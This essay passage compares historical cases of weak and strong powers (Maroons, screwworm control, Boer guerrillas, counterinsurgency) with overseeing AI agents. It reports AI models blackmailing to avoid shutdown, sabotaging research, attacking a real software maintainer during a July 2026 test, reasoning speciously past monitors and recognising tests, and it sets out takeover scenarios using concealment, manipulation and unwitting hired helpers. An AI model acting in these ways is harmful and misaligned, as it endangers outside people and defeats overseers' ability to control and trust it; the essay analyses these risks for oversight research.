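Some weaker groups have forced stronger powers to negotiate. In Jamaica, people who escaped from slavery, and their descendants, formed communities in the mountains and became known as Maroons. They numbered perhaps a thousand when the British fought them through the 1730s. The colony had soldiers, money and naval support, but finding and holding the Maroon settlements would have taken more men and money than it was willing to commit. In 1739 it signed treaties that recognised the Maroons' freedom and their right to land.

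The Dutch made similar agreements in Suriname with the Ndyuka in 1760 and the Saamaka in 1762. Both groups lived deep in the rainforest and raided plantations. The Dutch acknowledged their freedom and promised them regular deliveries of goods.

In return, the Maroons promised to send back new runaways, and those in Jamaica also agreed to fight rebels and foreign invaders. White representatives of the government lived in the Jamaican Maroon towns. In 1760 Maroon fighters helped put down a large slave revolt, and one of them shot its leader, Tacky. The treaties therefore gave the colonial government more control over the enslaved majority, although it had given up trying to rule the Maroons. It used former opponents as intermediaries, much as the British did with princes in India.

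The arrangement did not protect every community. When the Maroons of Trelawny Town in Jamaica rebelled in 1795, the government sent several thousand troops and brought in hunting dogs from Cuba. The rebels surrendered after a British general promised not to deport them, but the colony deported more than 500 to Nova Scotia. In 1694, after decades of war, Portuguese colonial forces destroyed Palmares, the largest such community in Brazil. Many smaller settlements lasted only a short time and left few records, so the famous treaties make escape look more successful than it usually was.

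All of these communities relied on territory where the colonial army was weak. An AI agent on its developer's computers has no comparable refuge. The comparison fits better once copies run on machines the developer cannot reach, as also happens with publicly downloadable models, which cannot be recalled.

### Pests that came back

A campaign against a numerous opponent can succeed for decades and then fail because the effort slackens. In the 1950s and 1960s, the World Health Organization tried to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Sri Lanka recorded fewer than 20 cases in 1963. The government then cut back spraying, and in 1969 the country had more than half a million cases. Mosquitoes there later became resistant to DDT.

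The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, including people. In the 1950s, American scientists began breeding huge numbers of the flies, sterilising the males with radiation and releasing them. Because a female usually mates only once, one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. By 2006, the United States and its partners had used this method to clear the fly from North and Central America, down to the border between Panama and Colombia. They kept releasing sterile flies there as a barrier against the population in South America.

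The barrier then failed. Panama had averaged about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it recorded more than 6,500. Illegal transport of infested cattle helped the fly move north through Central America, and it reached southern Mexico in November 2024. By September 2025 it was in the Mexican state of Nuevo León, less than 70 miles from the United States. The plant in Panama could produce about 100 million sterile flies a week, about a fifth of what a now-closed Mexican plant produced at the earlier campaign's peak. The US government is planning a plant in Texas that could produce 300 million a week.

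People are more capable than screwworm flies, and their method of controlling the flies still works. But the flies survived in South America, so control in the north lasted only while people kept paying for enough releases of sterile flies, inspections and limits on cattle movement. Unlike the smallpox campaign, the screwworm campaign could never stop. Oversight of AI agents seems likely to need the same continuous effort, since developers keep releasing new models and users keep giving them new tasks.

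### Overseers that train their agents

Unlike any of these authorities, an overseer of AI agents can change what the agents tend to do by training them, and every copy of the trained model then behaves in the new way.

Colonial governments tried something similar by slower means. In 1835 the British official Thomas Macaulay called for an English education that would produce a class of Indians with English tastes and opinions, who would interpret between the rulers and the population. The schools produced lawyers and administrators who served the government, but also many leaders of the independence movement, some of whom used English political ideas to argue against British rule.

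AI developers can test their training much more thoroughly, because they can put a model into thousands of invented situations, retrain it and repeat the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct one kind of misconduct this way. In fictional tests, some earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

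| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A set of such explained examples almost three times as large | About 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they differ so much from the tests. In them, the AI only discusses a dilemma that a person faces, while in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act. The advice set needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of explained examples, and the model trained on it also did better in a separate, broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than showing the conduct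 alone.

In another experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after a model was trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The improvements persisted through later training for other purposes.

Training on scenarios similar to the tests produced a more worrying result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than later models that Anthropic had trained differently. The researchers warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. So a low score may mean only that the overseer has taught the model to pass that test.

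OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach, which added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI calls these results early and suggests that other versions of the approach might work. The two sets of results may differ because of the choice of documents or models, so neither settles how well document training works in general.

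Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they acted as agents with software tools. They add that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is "often insufficient". Some training carries over surprisingly well, as it did in the experiments with ethical advice, but developers cannot yet assume that a given kind will.

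Training therefore gives overseers an advantage over a colonial governor, who could not change every clerk's habits overnight. But this advantage does not depend on the overseer being more capable than the agent. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice examples that improved Claude Sonnet 4. They chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. Sonnet 4 worked from written principles and had time to revise its answers, and people decided what to keep.

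### A test incident in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing how well AI agents based on several models could solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

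Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs involved its Claude Mythos 5 model, which the institute tested in 43 runs overall. In the worst of the nine, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

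To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation that could not affect anyone (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of past work that the model was continuing from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

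An overseer who had only questioned Mythos 5 about such cases would have got mostly correct answers and learned little about what it would do. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in only three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this.

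They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models sometimes gave invalid arguments that the person was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 did so most often. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the answer that would have allowed the task to continue. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The researchers cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made it seem justified.

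A larger experiment put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. The researchers also examined why models sometimes did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
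| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that never attempted delivery may have stopped for very different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or not allowed, which is closer to what an overseer wants.

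Even that result is uncertain. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, whereas newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, though the attacks were still outside its instructions.

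The overseer may not have been the more capable party in July. The institute was running the challenge to find out how good the agents were at hacking. In the later simulations, Claude Opus 5 acted as auditor for every model, including some that may have been stronger. The institute's main advantages were that it owned the computers and could cut the connection. Greater skill might have helped it notice the attacks sooner, but the institute could have prevented them all by leaving the internet off, as it now does in such tests. It has since worked on better isolation and monitoring, which are meant to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

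### What companies and outside reviewers can tell

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without the company knowing. If they were, according to the report, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways this assessment could be wrong, such as the models having stronger hidden abilities, or recognising tests more often, than the company believes.

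In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

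This gives the oversight assumption some support, since METR relied on the limits of what the models could do. But METR was not confirming that the overseer could see what the models were doing. If the models' limited abilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, unless oversight improves too.

METR's reviewers were not clearly more capable than the models either, and they saw only what the company chose to show them. Anthropic included Claude's review of its risk assessment, though Claude was one of the models being assessed. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent evidence that the model is safe.

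Companies also have the reason for silence that Scott found among officials. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress and later walked back. Claude had broken into outside systems, and the letter described these incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration gave the models internet access, but it does not explain why they attacked.

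Results also differ greatly between models from the same developer. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking challenges, the rate of attempted delivery ranged from 0% to 60% among Anthropic's models and from 0% to 32% among OpenAI's.

A developer's general skill and resources are therefore not enough to determine how well its agents behave. The newer Anthropic models kept to the rules in nearly all test runs, but even a rule-breaking rate of 0.3%, like that of Mythos 5.1, may be too high for a company that runs millions of tasks and has to find the bad ones. The same models might also break the rules more often in work that does not look like a test.

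## Removing an opponent and obtaining its obedience

An overseer that cannot trust its agents can delete them, but then nobody does the work. How much superior capability helps the stronger side therefore depends on what it needs from the weaker one. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues in an article, *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), and a book, *Who Wins?* (2012), that powerful states fail in war mostly when their aims depend on the other side's cooperation.

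### Force and compliance

A state can achieve a brute-force objective, such as seizing territory or removing a government, by force alone, but it achieves a coercive objective only if the target changes its behaviour. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations tried to coerce it into withdrawing by imposing sanctions and setting a deadline of 15 January 1991, which Saddam Hussein ignored. An American-led coalition then drove his army out in about six weeks, without needing him to agree to withdraw.

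The difficulty of seizing territory depends mainly on the forces defending it, which an attacker can estimate from their numbers and weapons. Forcing an opponent to comply is harder to plan for because it depends on how much the opponent will endure, which nobody can measure beforehand. A strong state may therefore start a war expecting acceptable losses, find that its opponent won't give in, and stop once winning would require greater losses than victory is worth.

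Suppose a state will accept losses of up to 20 to get what it wants. If it can achieve this by force alone with losses of 10, it succeeds. If instead it needs the target to comply, and the losses required to wear the target down are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, it succeeds one time in three and otherwise loses 20 for nothing. If it became strong enough to do the same damage with half the losses, it would succeed two times in three. Greater strength therefore helps a state obtain compliance too, but can't guarantee it from people who would rather die than give in.

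Mack attributes the defeats of strong states to unequal stakes, while Arreguín-Toft attributes them to mismatched strategies. Sullivan agrees that both matter but thinks they explain too little, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. A powerful country can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and then switch to another. Resolve doesn't explain the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War either, since many analysts had expected a weaker but very determined Iraqi army to put up a hard fight.

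### Major powers since 1945

Sullivan's data cover 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major power failed in 39% of them. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile that summarises her publications, adds that weaker sides thwarted almost two-thirds of the aims that required their compliance. An article she published in 2008 compares the two kinds of intervention:

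| | Aims that force can achieve | Aims that need the target's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15 months | 36 months |
| Main aim achieved | 75% | Under 50% |

Major powers thus failed in a quarter of the interventions whose aims did not depend on compliance. In her book, she makes a stronger claim about a narrower group of cases, arguing that strong states almost always succeed when they send ground forces to seize territory or overthrow a foreign government.

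Sullivan also built a statistical model to estimate a major power's chance of success. She placed each objective on a scale from brute force to coercion, and recorded whether the opponent was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally.

| Conflict | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| US in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93% |
| US in Iraq, 2003: removing the government | Almost 70% |
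| US in Iraq afterwards: keeping a new government in power | Just under 26% |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–88 | 7% |

The two Iraq estimates concern the same army in the same country, but the chance of success falls because the United States changed its objective and much of the population did not support the new government. The Soviet war in Afghanistan went through a similar change. Soviet special forces killed the Afghan president in December 1979, and Moscow installed a successor within days. The Soviet army then fought for nine years without getting the rest of the country to accept the new government.

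The model correctly predicted the outcome of 80% of the conflicts. Predicting a major-power victory every time would have been right in 61%, so the model is an improvement but far from reliable. If Sullivan tested it on the same wars she used to build it, it would probably do worse on new ones.

States also choose their aims, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. A government may turn to coercion because force cannot solve its problem, in which case the problem might have been harder from the start. Aims can also change during a war, and a researcher has to decide which one to count. The 2003 invasion of Iraq looks like a quick success if the aim was to remove Saddam Hussein. It is much harder to score if the aim was a stable and friendly government, because the political system set up under the occupation has outlasted it, but the country went through years of civil war.

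Sullivan found that worry about the costs of withdrawing can affect the public's willingness to continue a war more than worry about the costs of fighting, which may help explain why coercive interventions last so long. The war-weary public that Mack describes does not always want to withdraw, even when a war is going badly.

### Occupation as police work

An army in battle faces an organised force that can retreat, collapse or surrender. An occupying power has to get millions of people to follow its rules in daily life, when no soldier is nearby. This is closer to policing than to battle, because the occupier has to announce rules, identify and punish those who break them, and leave everyone else alone. Better aircraft and artillery help little with most of these tasks.

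The occupier can avoid much of this work if the enemy's own leaders surrender and make their people obey. In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender, and millions of Japanese soldiers laid down their arms. The occupation then governed largely through Japanese ministries. In Iraq in 2003, the American-led occupation dissolved the army and dismissed many ruling-party officials. It then had to build new institutions while fighting an insurgency.

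A side that wants obedience has good reason to keep its opponent's government working, while a side that only wants to end resistance might destroy that government first. If an AI attacked the world's governments, people would find it harder to fight back together, but the AI would also lose the organisations best able to pass on its orders.

A common planning rule for occupations is about one soldier or police officer for every 50 inhabitants, which would be 160 million for eight billion people. The British governed India with about one soldier for every 1,300 people by relying on local intermediaries. The 300 million AI copies that Karnofsky estimates would outnumber the 160 million, but copies without bodies cannot search houses or arrest people.

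### The Boers' bet on British restraint

Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrillas leave their families under the enemy's control, so the harm they risk by fighting this way depends on the enemy's purpose and restraint. The Boers, white settlers of mostly Dutch descent, learned this in the South African War of 1899–1902, when Britain conquered their two republics.

British troops took Bloemfontein, the first Boer capital to fall, on 13 March 1900. The Boer leaders met four days later to decide whether to keep fighting. According to Arreguín-Toft, the commanders were closely divided, and faith in British civility was the deciding factor in choosing guerrilla war. They planned to fight in small mobile units, attack British supply lines and prolong the war (Wessels, 2011, *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902*). They hoped the cost would turn British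 politics against the war and bring a more favourable peace.

The Boers' new strategy worked well at first. On 31 March about 1,500 Boers surprised a British force of 1,800 at Sannaspos and captured 426 soldiers, while losing three men. The British took Pretoria, the other capital, in June. Their commander, Lord Roberts, handed over to Lord Kitchener in November, convinced that only police work remained, but the fighting lasted another eighteen months and Britain needed up to 240,000 troops. According to Wessels, Britain controlled only the parts of the conquered republics within range of its guns. In early 1901 Christiaan de Wet, the best-known guerrilla commander, escaped 14,000 pursuers.

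Roberts had begun to burn farms that supplied the guerrillas, and Kitchener greatly expanded the policy. British troops destroyed about 30,000 white farmhouses, along with the homes of black farm workers, and confined civilians in camps. Wessels estimates that at least 31,000 of about 145,000 white inmates and at least 23,000 of about 140,000 black inmates died. He attributes the deaths to neglect and bad administration rather than a plan to kill. Arreguín-Toft puts the deaths of Boer women and children alone at up to 28,000, more than the combat losses of both sides combined.

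By April 1902 only about 21,000 Boers were still fighting, many without horses, rifles or ammunition. On 31 May their delegates accepted the British terms by 54 votes to 6, partly because of the suffering in the camps, but also because they faced a much larger army and growing numbers of black people fighting on the British side. Wessels thinks that the Boers could not have won after their heavy defeat at Paardeberg in February 1900, and that the guerrilla war only delayed their defeat while civilians suffered terribly.

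Even after Britain abandoned the restraint the Boers had relied on, it wanted a peaceful colony and needed Boer leaders to make their men stop fighting. It promised eventual self-government and money for rebuilding, and it agreed to postpone any decision on votes for black people until after self-government. In 1910 Louis Botha, formerly one of the main guerrilla commanders, became the first prime minister of the Union of South Africa. Britain had removed the two republics as opponents but had to share control with the Boers.

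An enemy that only wants people gone does not need such a settlement. In the summer of 1942, German forces deported most of the Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto to a death camp. When they came for the rest in April 1943, those who remained knew that obedience would not save them, and the ghetto's fighters held out for nearly a month. The Germans burned the ghetto block by block. The fighters made the operation slower and harder, but they could not make it pointless by refusing to cooperate.

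### What a superior AI would need

AI systems currently depend on people to run power stations, make computer chips and repair almost everything. An AI that took power now would aim to make people obey it, whatever it thought of them, because a dead or hostile workforce would endanger its survival. It might avoid part of the problem by paying for the work, since both sides can gain from trade. If it used threats, workers could slow down or make mistakes that were hard to distinguish from sabotage.

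Once machines could do this work, the AI would only need people not to interfere, and the failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan would be much less reassuring. The AI might achieve its aim by guarding its facilities and destroying any laboratory that tried to build a rival.

RAND warns that a software update alone might give a hostile AI control of millions of robots. This could shorten the time an AI depended on human labour. But robots need spare parts, electricity and maintenance, so an AI could control many of them without being able to replace the economy that produced them. It could wait to act until it had both the robots and a replacement for that economy, unless people discovered what it was planning.

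Killing everyone would be the most extreme form of removal. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined how difficult this would be for an AI. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his colleagues began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for any AI to pose a conclusive threat of extinction. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try to.

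They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but the team could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate. In their view, an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems needed to carry it out
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
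- the ability to carry on after human society collapsed

Because removing an opponent would require human help, an attempt might still have to begin with getting people to comply. But the helpers would not have to know what they were helping with, and capable robots could replace some of them.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities would help an AI escape human control, but none would by itself make people obey. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so the judgment may not hold for long.

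RAND's finding is less reassuring about human defeat than about human extinction. RAND counted an attack as a failure if a few thousand people survived, because they could eventually rebuild the population. But a few thousand survivors on remote islands could not run a chip factory or threaten a data centre, so an AI that wanted people out of its way could stop far short of killing everyone.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, makes the related objection that conquerors seldom need to kill all their opponents. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

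This is a good objection to using extinction as the test. But it makes the AI's success depend on obedience, the kind of aim that strong states have achieved least reliably. The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how much harm an occupier can do with only partial obedience. The Dutch held mass strikes in 1941 and 1943, and hundreds of thousands of people went into hiding. But most officials stayed at their posts, and their population records helped the Germans deport and murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

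Dutch forces surrendered to prevent more bombing, expecting that most people would live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no similar reason to surrender. The Observatory's scenario therefore works best if the AI keeps its purpose secret, or if people find out too late to do anything about it.

### Whether obedience could become cheap

Past occupiers often knew little about the people they ruled and were bad at winning them over. The Observatory suggests that an AI could do better by manipulating what people see in the media, so they might not resist at all. It could also steal money and hire people to do what it needed.

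Sullivan's theory helps explain why persuasion could matter so much. If compliance is hard to obtain because people will endure a great deal before they give in, persuasion could make it easier by reducing their will to resist. An AI that predicted people's reactions well could also avoid making demands they would fight over. British officials in India kept many of their demands modest for much the same reason.

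Surveillance also makes obedience easier to obtain, because it lets a ruler punish only the people who disobeyed. Surveillance by people takes a lot of staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees, or roughly one for every 180 people in the country, as well as many informers. Software could read messages and listen to calls at a small fraction of that cost.

But surveillance was not enough to save the East German government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities expected the march and had police and soldiers ready, but did not use them to stop it. The government fell within months. An AI with obedient machines might not hold back, so the case is reassuring mainly about rulers who need people to enforce their orders.

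North Korea is a more worrying precedent. Its government has held power since 1948 through surveillance, propaganda and severe punishment, for most of that time without advanced AI. Foreign occupations may therefore make lasting obedience look harder than it is, because people under occupation can hope that the foreigners will eventually leave. People ruled by an AI would have little reason to expect it to leave.

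Payment has a mixed record. In a 2011 article summarised by Scholars Strategy Network, Sullivan and her co-authors found that, with few exceptions, more American military aid made recipient countries less cooperative. A government can take the money and still follow its own policy. An AI that hired individuals could pay them for each task only after they finished it, and many of them might never learn who employed them. This would give the AI useful labour without making a whole population obey.

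An occupier could plausibly obtain obedience with little effort when its demands are minor or people do not understand their purpose. This seems less plausible for open demands that would leave people defenceless, because they would have an obvious reason to refuse. The Observatory acknowledges that its scenario is speculative, and no occupier has yet had tools like these.

### The work an overseer wants

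Overseers of AI agents always have a coercive aim, because they want useful work from agents that stay within their limits. Shutting the agents down is the brute-force option, and the UK AI Security Institute's quick containment of its July 2026 incident suggests that this is far easier than winning a war when the overseer owns the machines. Axios notes that researchers are also working on kill switches for rogue agents. The kill switches could fail if an agent learned to resist shutdown or copied itself to machines outside the overseer's reach.

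Even a perfect off-switch stops an agent's useful work along with its misconduct. Suppose a company's agents earn it 100 a month but cause an average of 30 in damage. Switching them off would cost the company 70 a month. If it could replace them with an older, fully reliable model that earned 60, it would still keep the newer agents until the damage rose above 40. With no replacement, it would keep them until the damage reached 100.

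A company will therefore put up with less misconduct from its agents if it has a good replacement for them. As it hands more of its work to agents and lets go of the people who used to do it, switching the agents off becomes more expensive, even though the off-switch works as well as before. The company may also ignore damage to others, so outsiders may want the agents stopped long before it does.

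Sullivan's success rates do not apply to AI agents. Her theory is about how much suffering a target will accept, and nobody knows whether an agent can suffer or holds out in any comparable way. An overseer can also retrain its agents, but it still depends on how they behave when nobody is checking, and deleting one disobedient copy does not change the others.

The Boer delegates could accept peace on behalf of nearly all their fighters. A developer can do something similar for agents that run on its own model by retraining it and replacing every copy it controls. No one has that authority over agents from many developers. An online marketplace that admits agents from fifty companies can ban the ones it catches cheating, but if one company retrains its model, the agents from the other forty-nine will behave as before.

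## Finding opponents who hide among others

An online marketplace can ban a cheating agent only if it knows which one is cheating. Armies that fight guerrillas have a similar difficulty, because the fighters dress like civilians and the real civilians don't point them out, out of sympathy or fear. Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, call his book and Fearon's 1995 article on bargaining arguably the most influential contributions to their field.

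The CIA estimated that American and allied forces in Vietnam carried out nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968. Fewer than 1% of them made contact with the guerrillas, by its estimate, so better weapons could not help in the rest. In 1993 MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, revealed that it spent 44% of its budget on countering the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had about 600 fighters. MI5's budget was many hundreds of millions of pounds, while the IRA's was perhaps £5 million.

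Guerrillas are very vulnerable once someone identifies them. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action. A strong army therefore gains a great deal from a little information, and the guerrillas' neighbours are the people most likely to have it.

### Why people inform

Kalyvas argues that what people do in a guerrilla war is a poor guide to what they believe. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, the communist Vietcong reported that 90% of the villagers actively supported the revolution. The government's village chief reported that more than 95% had voted in the latest election, nearly all for anti-communists. Many villagers evidently cooperated with whichever side was watching them.

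On his account, cooperation mostly follows control. During the American Revolution, loyalty to Britain flourished where British forces could arrive in large numbers and almost disappeared where they could not. An army that drives guerrillas out of a district may therefore start to get help there, even from people who preferred the guerrillas.

Informers also need protection from retaliation by allies of the people they betray. Suppose a villager values the removal of a local enemy at x and would lose y if that enemy's side retaliated. Informing is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below x/y. Kalyvas sets x at 33 and y at 100 in a simulation, so the villager informs only if that chance is below 33%.

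A side that firmly holds a village can keep the risk to its informers low. Where the two sides are about equally strong in a village, neither can protect its informers, so people denounce few opponents even though many may be secretly helping the enemy. The side that is stronger overall therefore gets good information in places it already controls but little in the places it is trying to win.

An army with enough soldiers can break this circle. If it occupies a village and stays, people begin to tell it who its opponents are, and it can then punish them rather than whole communities. But staying everywhere takes a lot of soldiers. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left, and that India still kept half a million men there because nobody knew who the militants were.

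Kalyvas first tested the theory on the Greek Civil War. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reports a later test using American military records on Vietnamese hamlets. The Vietcong killed chosen individuals most often in hamlets that they mostly, but not completely, controlled. The government side directed its heaviest bombing and shelling at hamlets under full Vietcong control, where it presumably had the fewest informers.

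Hiding may help rebels survive more than it helps them win. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) compared types of civil war using one dataset of 147 wars from 1944 to 2004 and another of conflicts up to 2008. Guerrilla wars lasted longest, but governments tended to win them, though Balcells and Kalyvas describe the finding about who won as weaker than their others.

### Machines and local knowledge

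If information matters this much, an army could become better at fighting but worse at finding its opponents. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that this happened to most of the world's armies after the First World War. They studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 people died in battle. They counted a government as winning if it destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without political concessions.

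| | Wars won before the First World War | Wars won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

Great powers had far more soldiers and money than other states, but they defeated guerrillas only slightly more often. The comparison is rough, since great powers often fought far from home and other states mostly fought their own rebels.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to changes in how armies got their supplies. Nineteenth-century soldiers took or bought most of their food from the people around them, often brutally, and in doing so learned the local language, the local quarrels and who mattered in each village. Modern armies depend on fuel and spare parts from home. Their soldiers live on large bases and travel in armoured vehicles, and many of them work on maintaining the machines. Railways had already begun to make armies less dependent on local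 people, and armies that used them before 1918 did somewhat worse against insurgents than armies that did not.

Lyall and Wilson estimate that, in wars against rebels after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut a state's chance of victory by 50%, though the margin of error runs from 7% to 89%. The effect remained after they allowed for foreign support for the rebels and foreign occupation, which also lowered the chance of victory. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm helicopters do, because governments may send them to the wars that are already hardest to win.

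They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th sent out 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said that nobody has much contact with people when driving at 20 or 30 miles an hour. Officers of the 101st received less information towards the end of their tours because Iraqis expected them to leave, which fits Kalyvas's argument about protection.

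Lyall and Wilson judge the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure, but they call the comparison suggestive. They surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and one of the two authors had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. The 4th also had to hold Tikrit, the home town of many of Saddam Hussein's generals.

Later research has complicated the case against mechanisation. In *Rage and the Machines?*, Mehrl (2023) found that more mechanised armies did not kill more civilians in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, as they should if they can't tell rebels from bystanders. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanised army. Mehrl suggests that armour makes an army stronger in battle but less well informed, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in how the army treats civilians. Rebels, he suggests, come under greater pressure and use more force to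 make civilians supply them and keep quiet. He regards the wider debate as unresolved.

In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie reports that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot between 2004 and 2008. Armour gives soldiers time to check a target, so they don't have to shoot back at once as they would in the open. He describes a tank-heavy American brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and made nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its armour to drive them out, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months.

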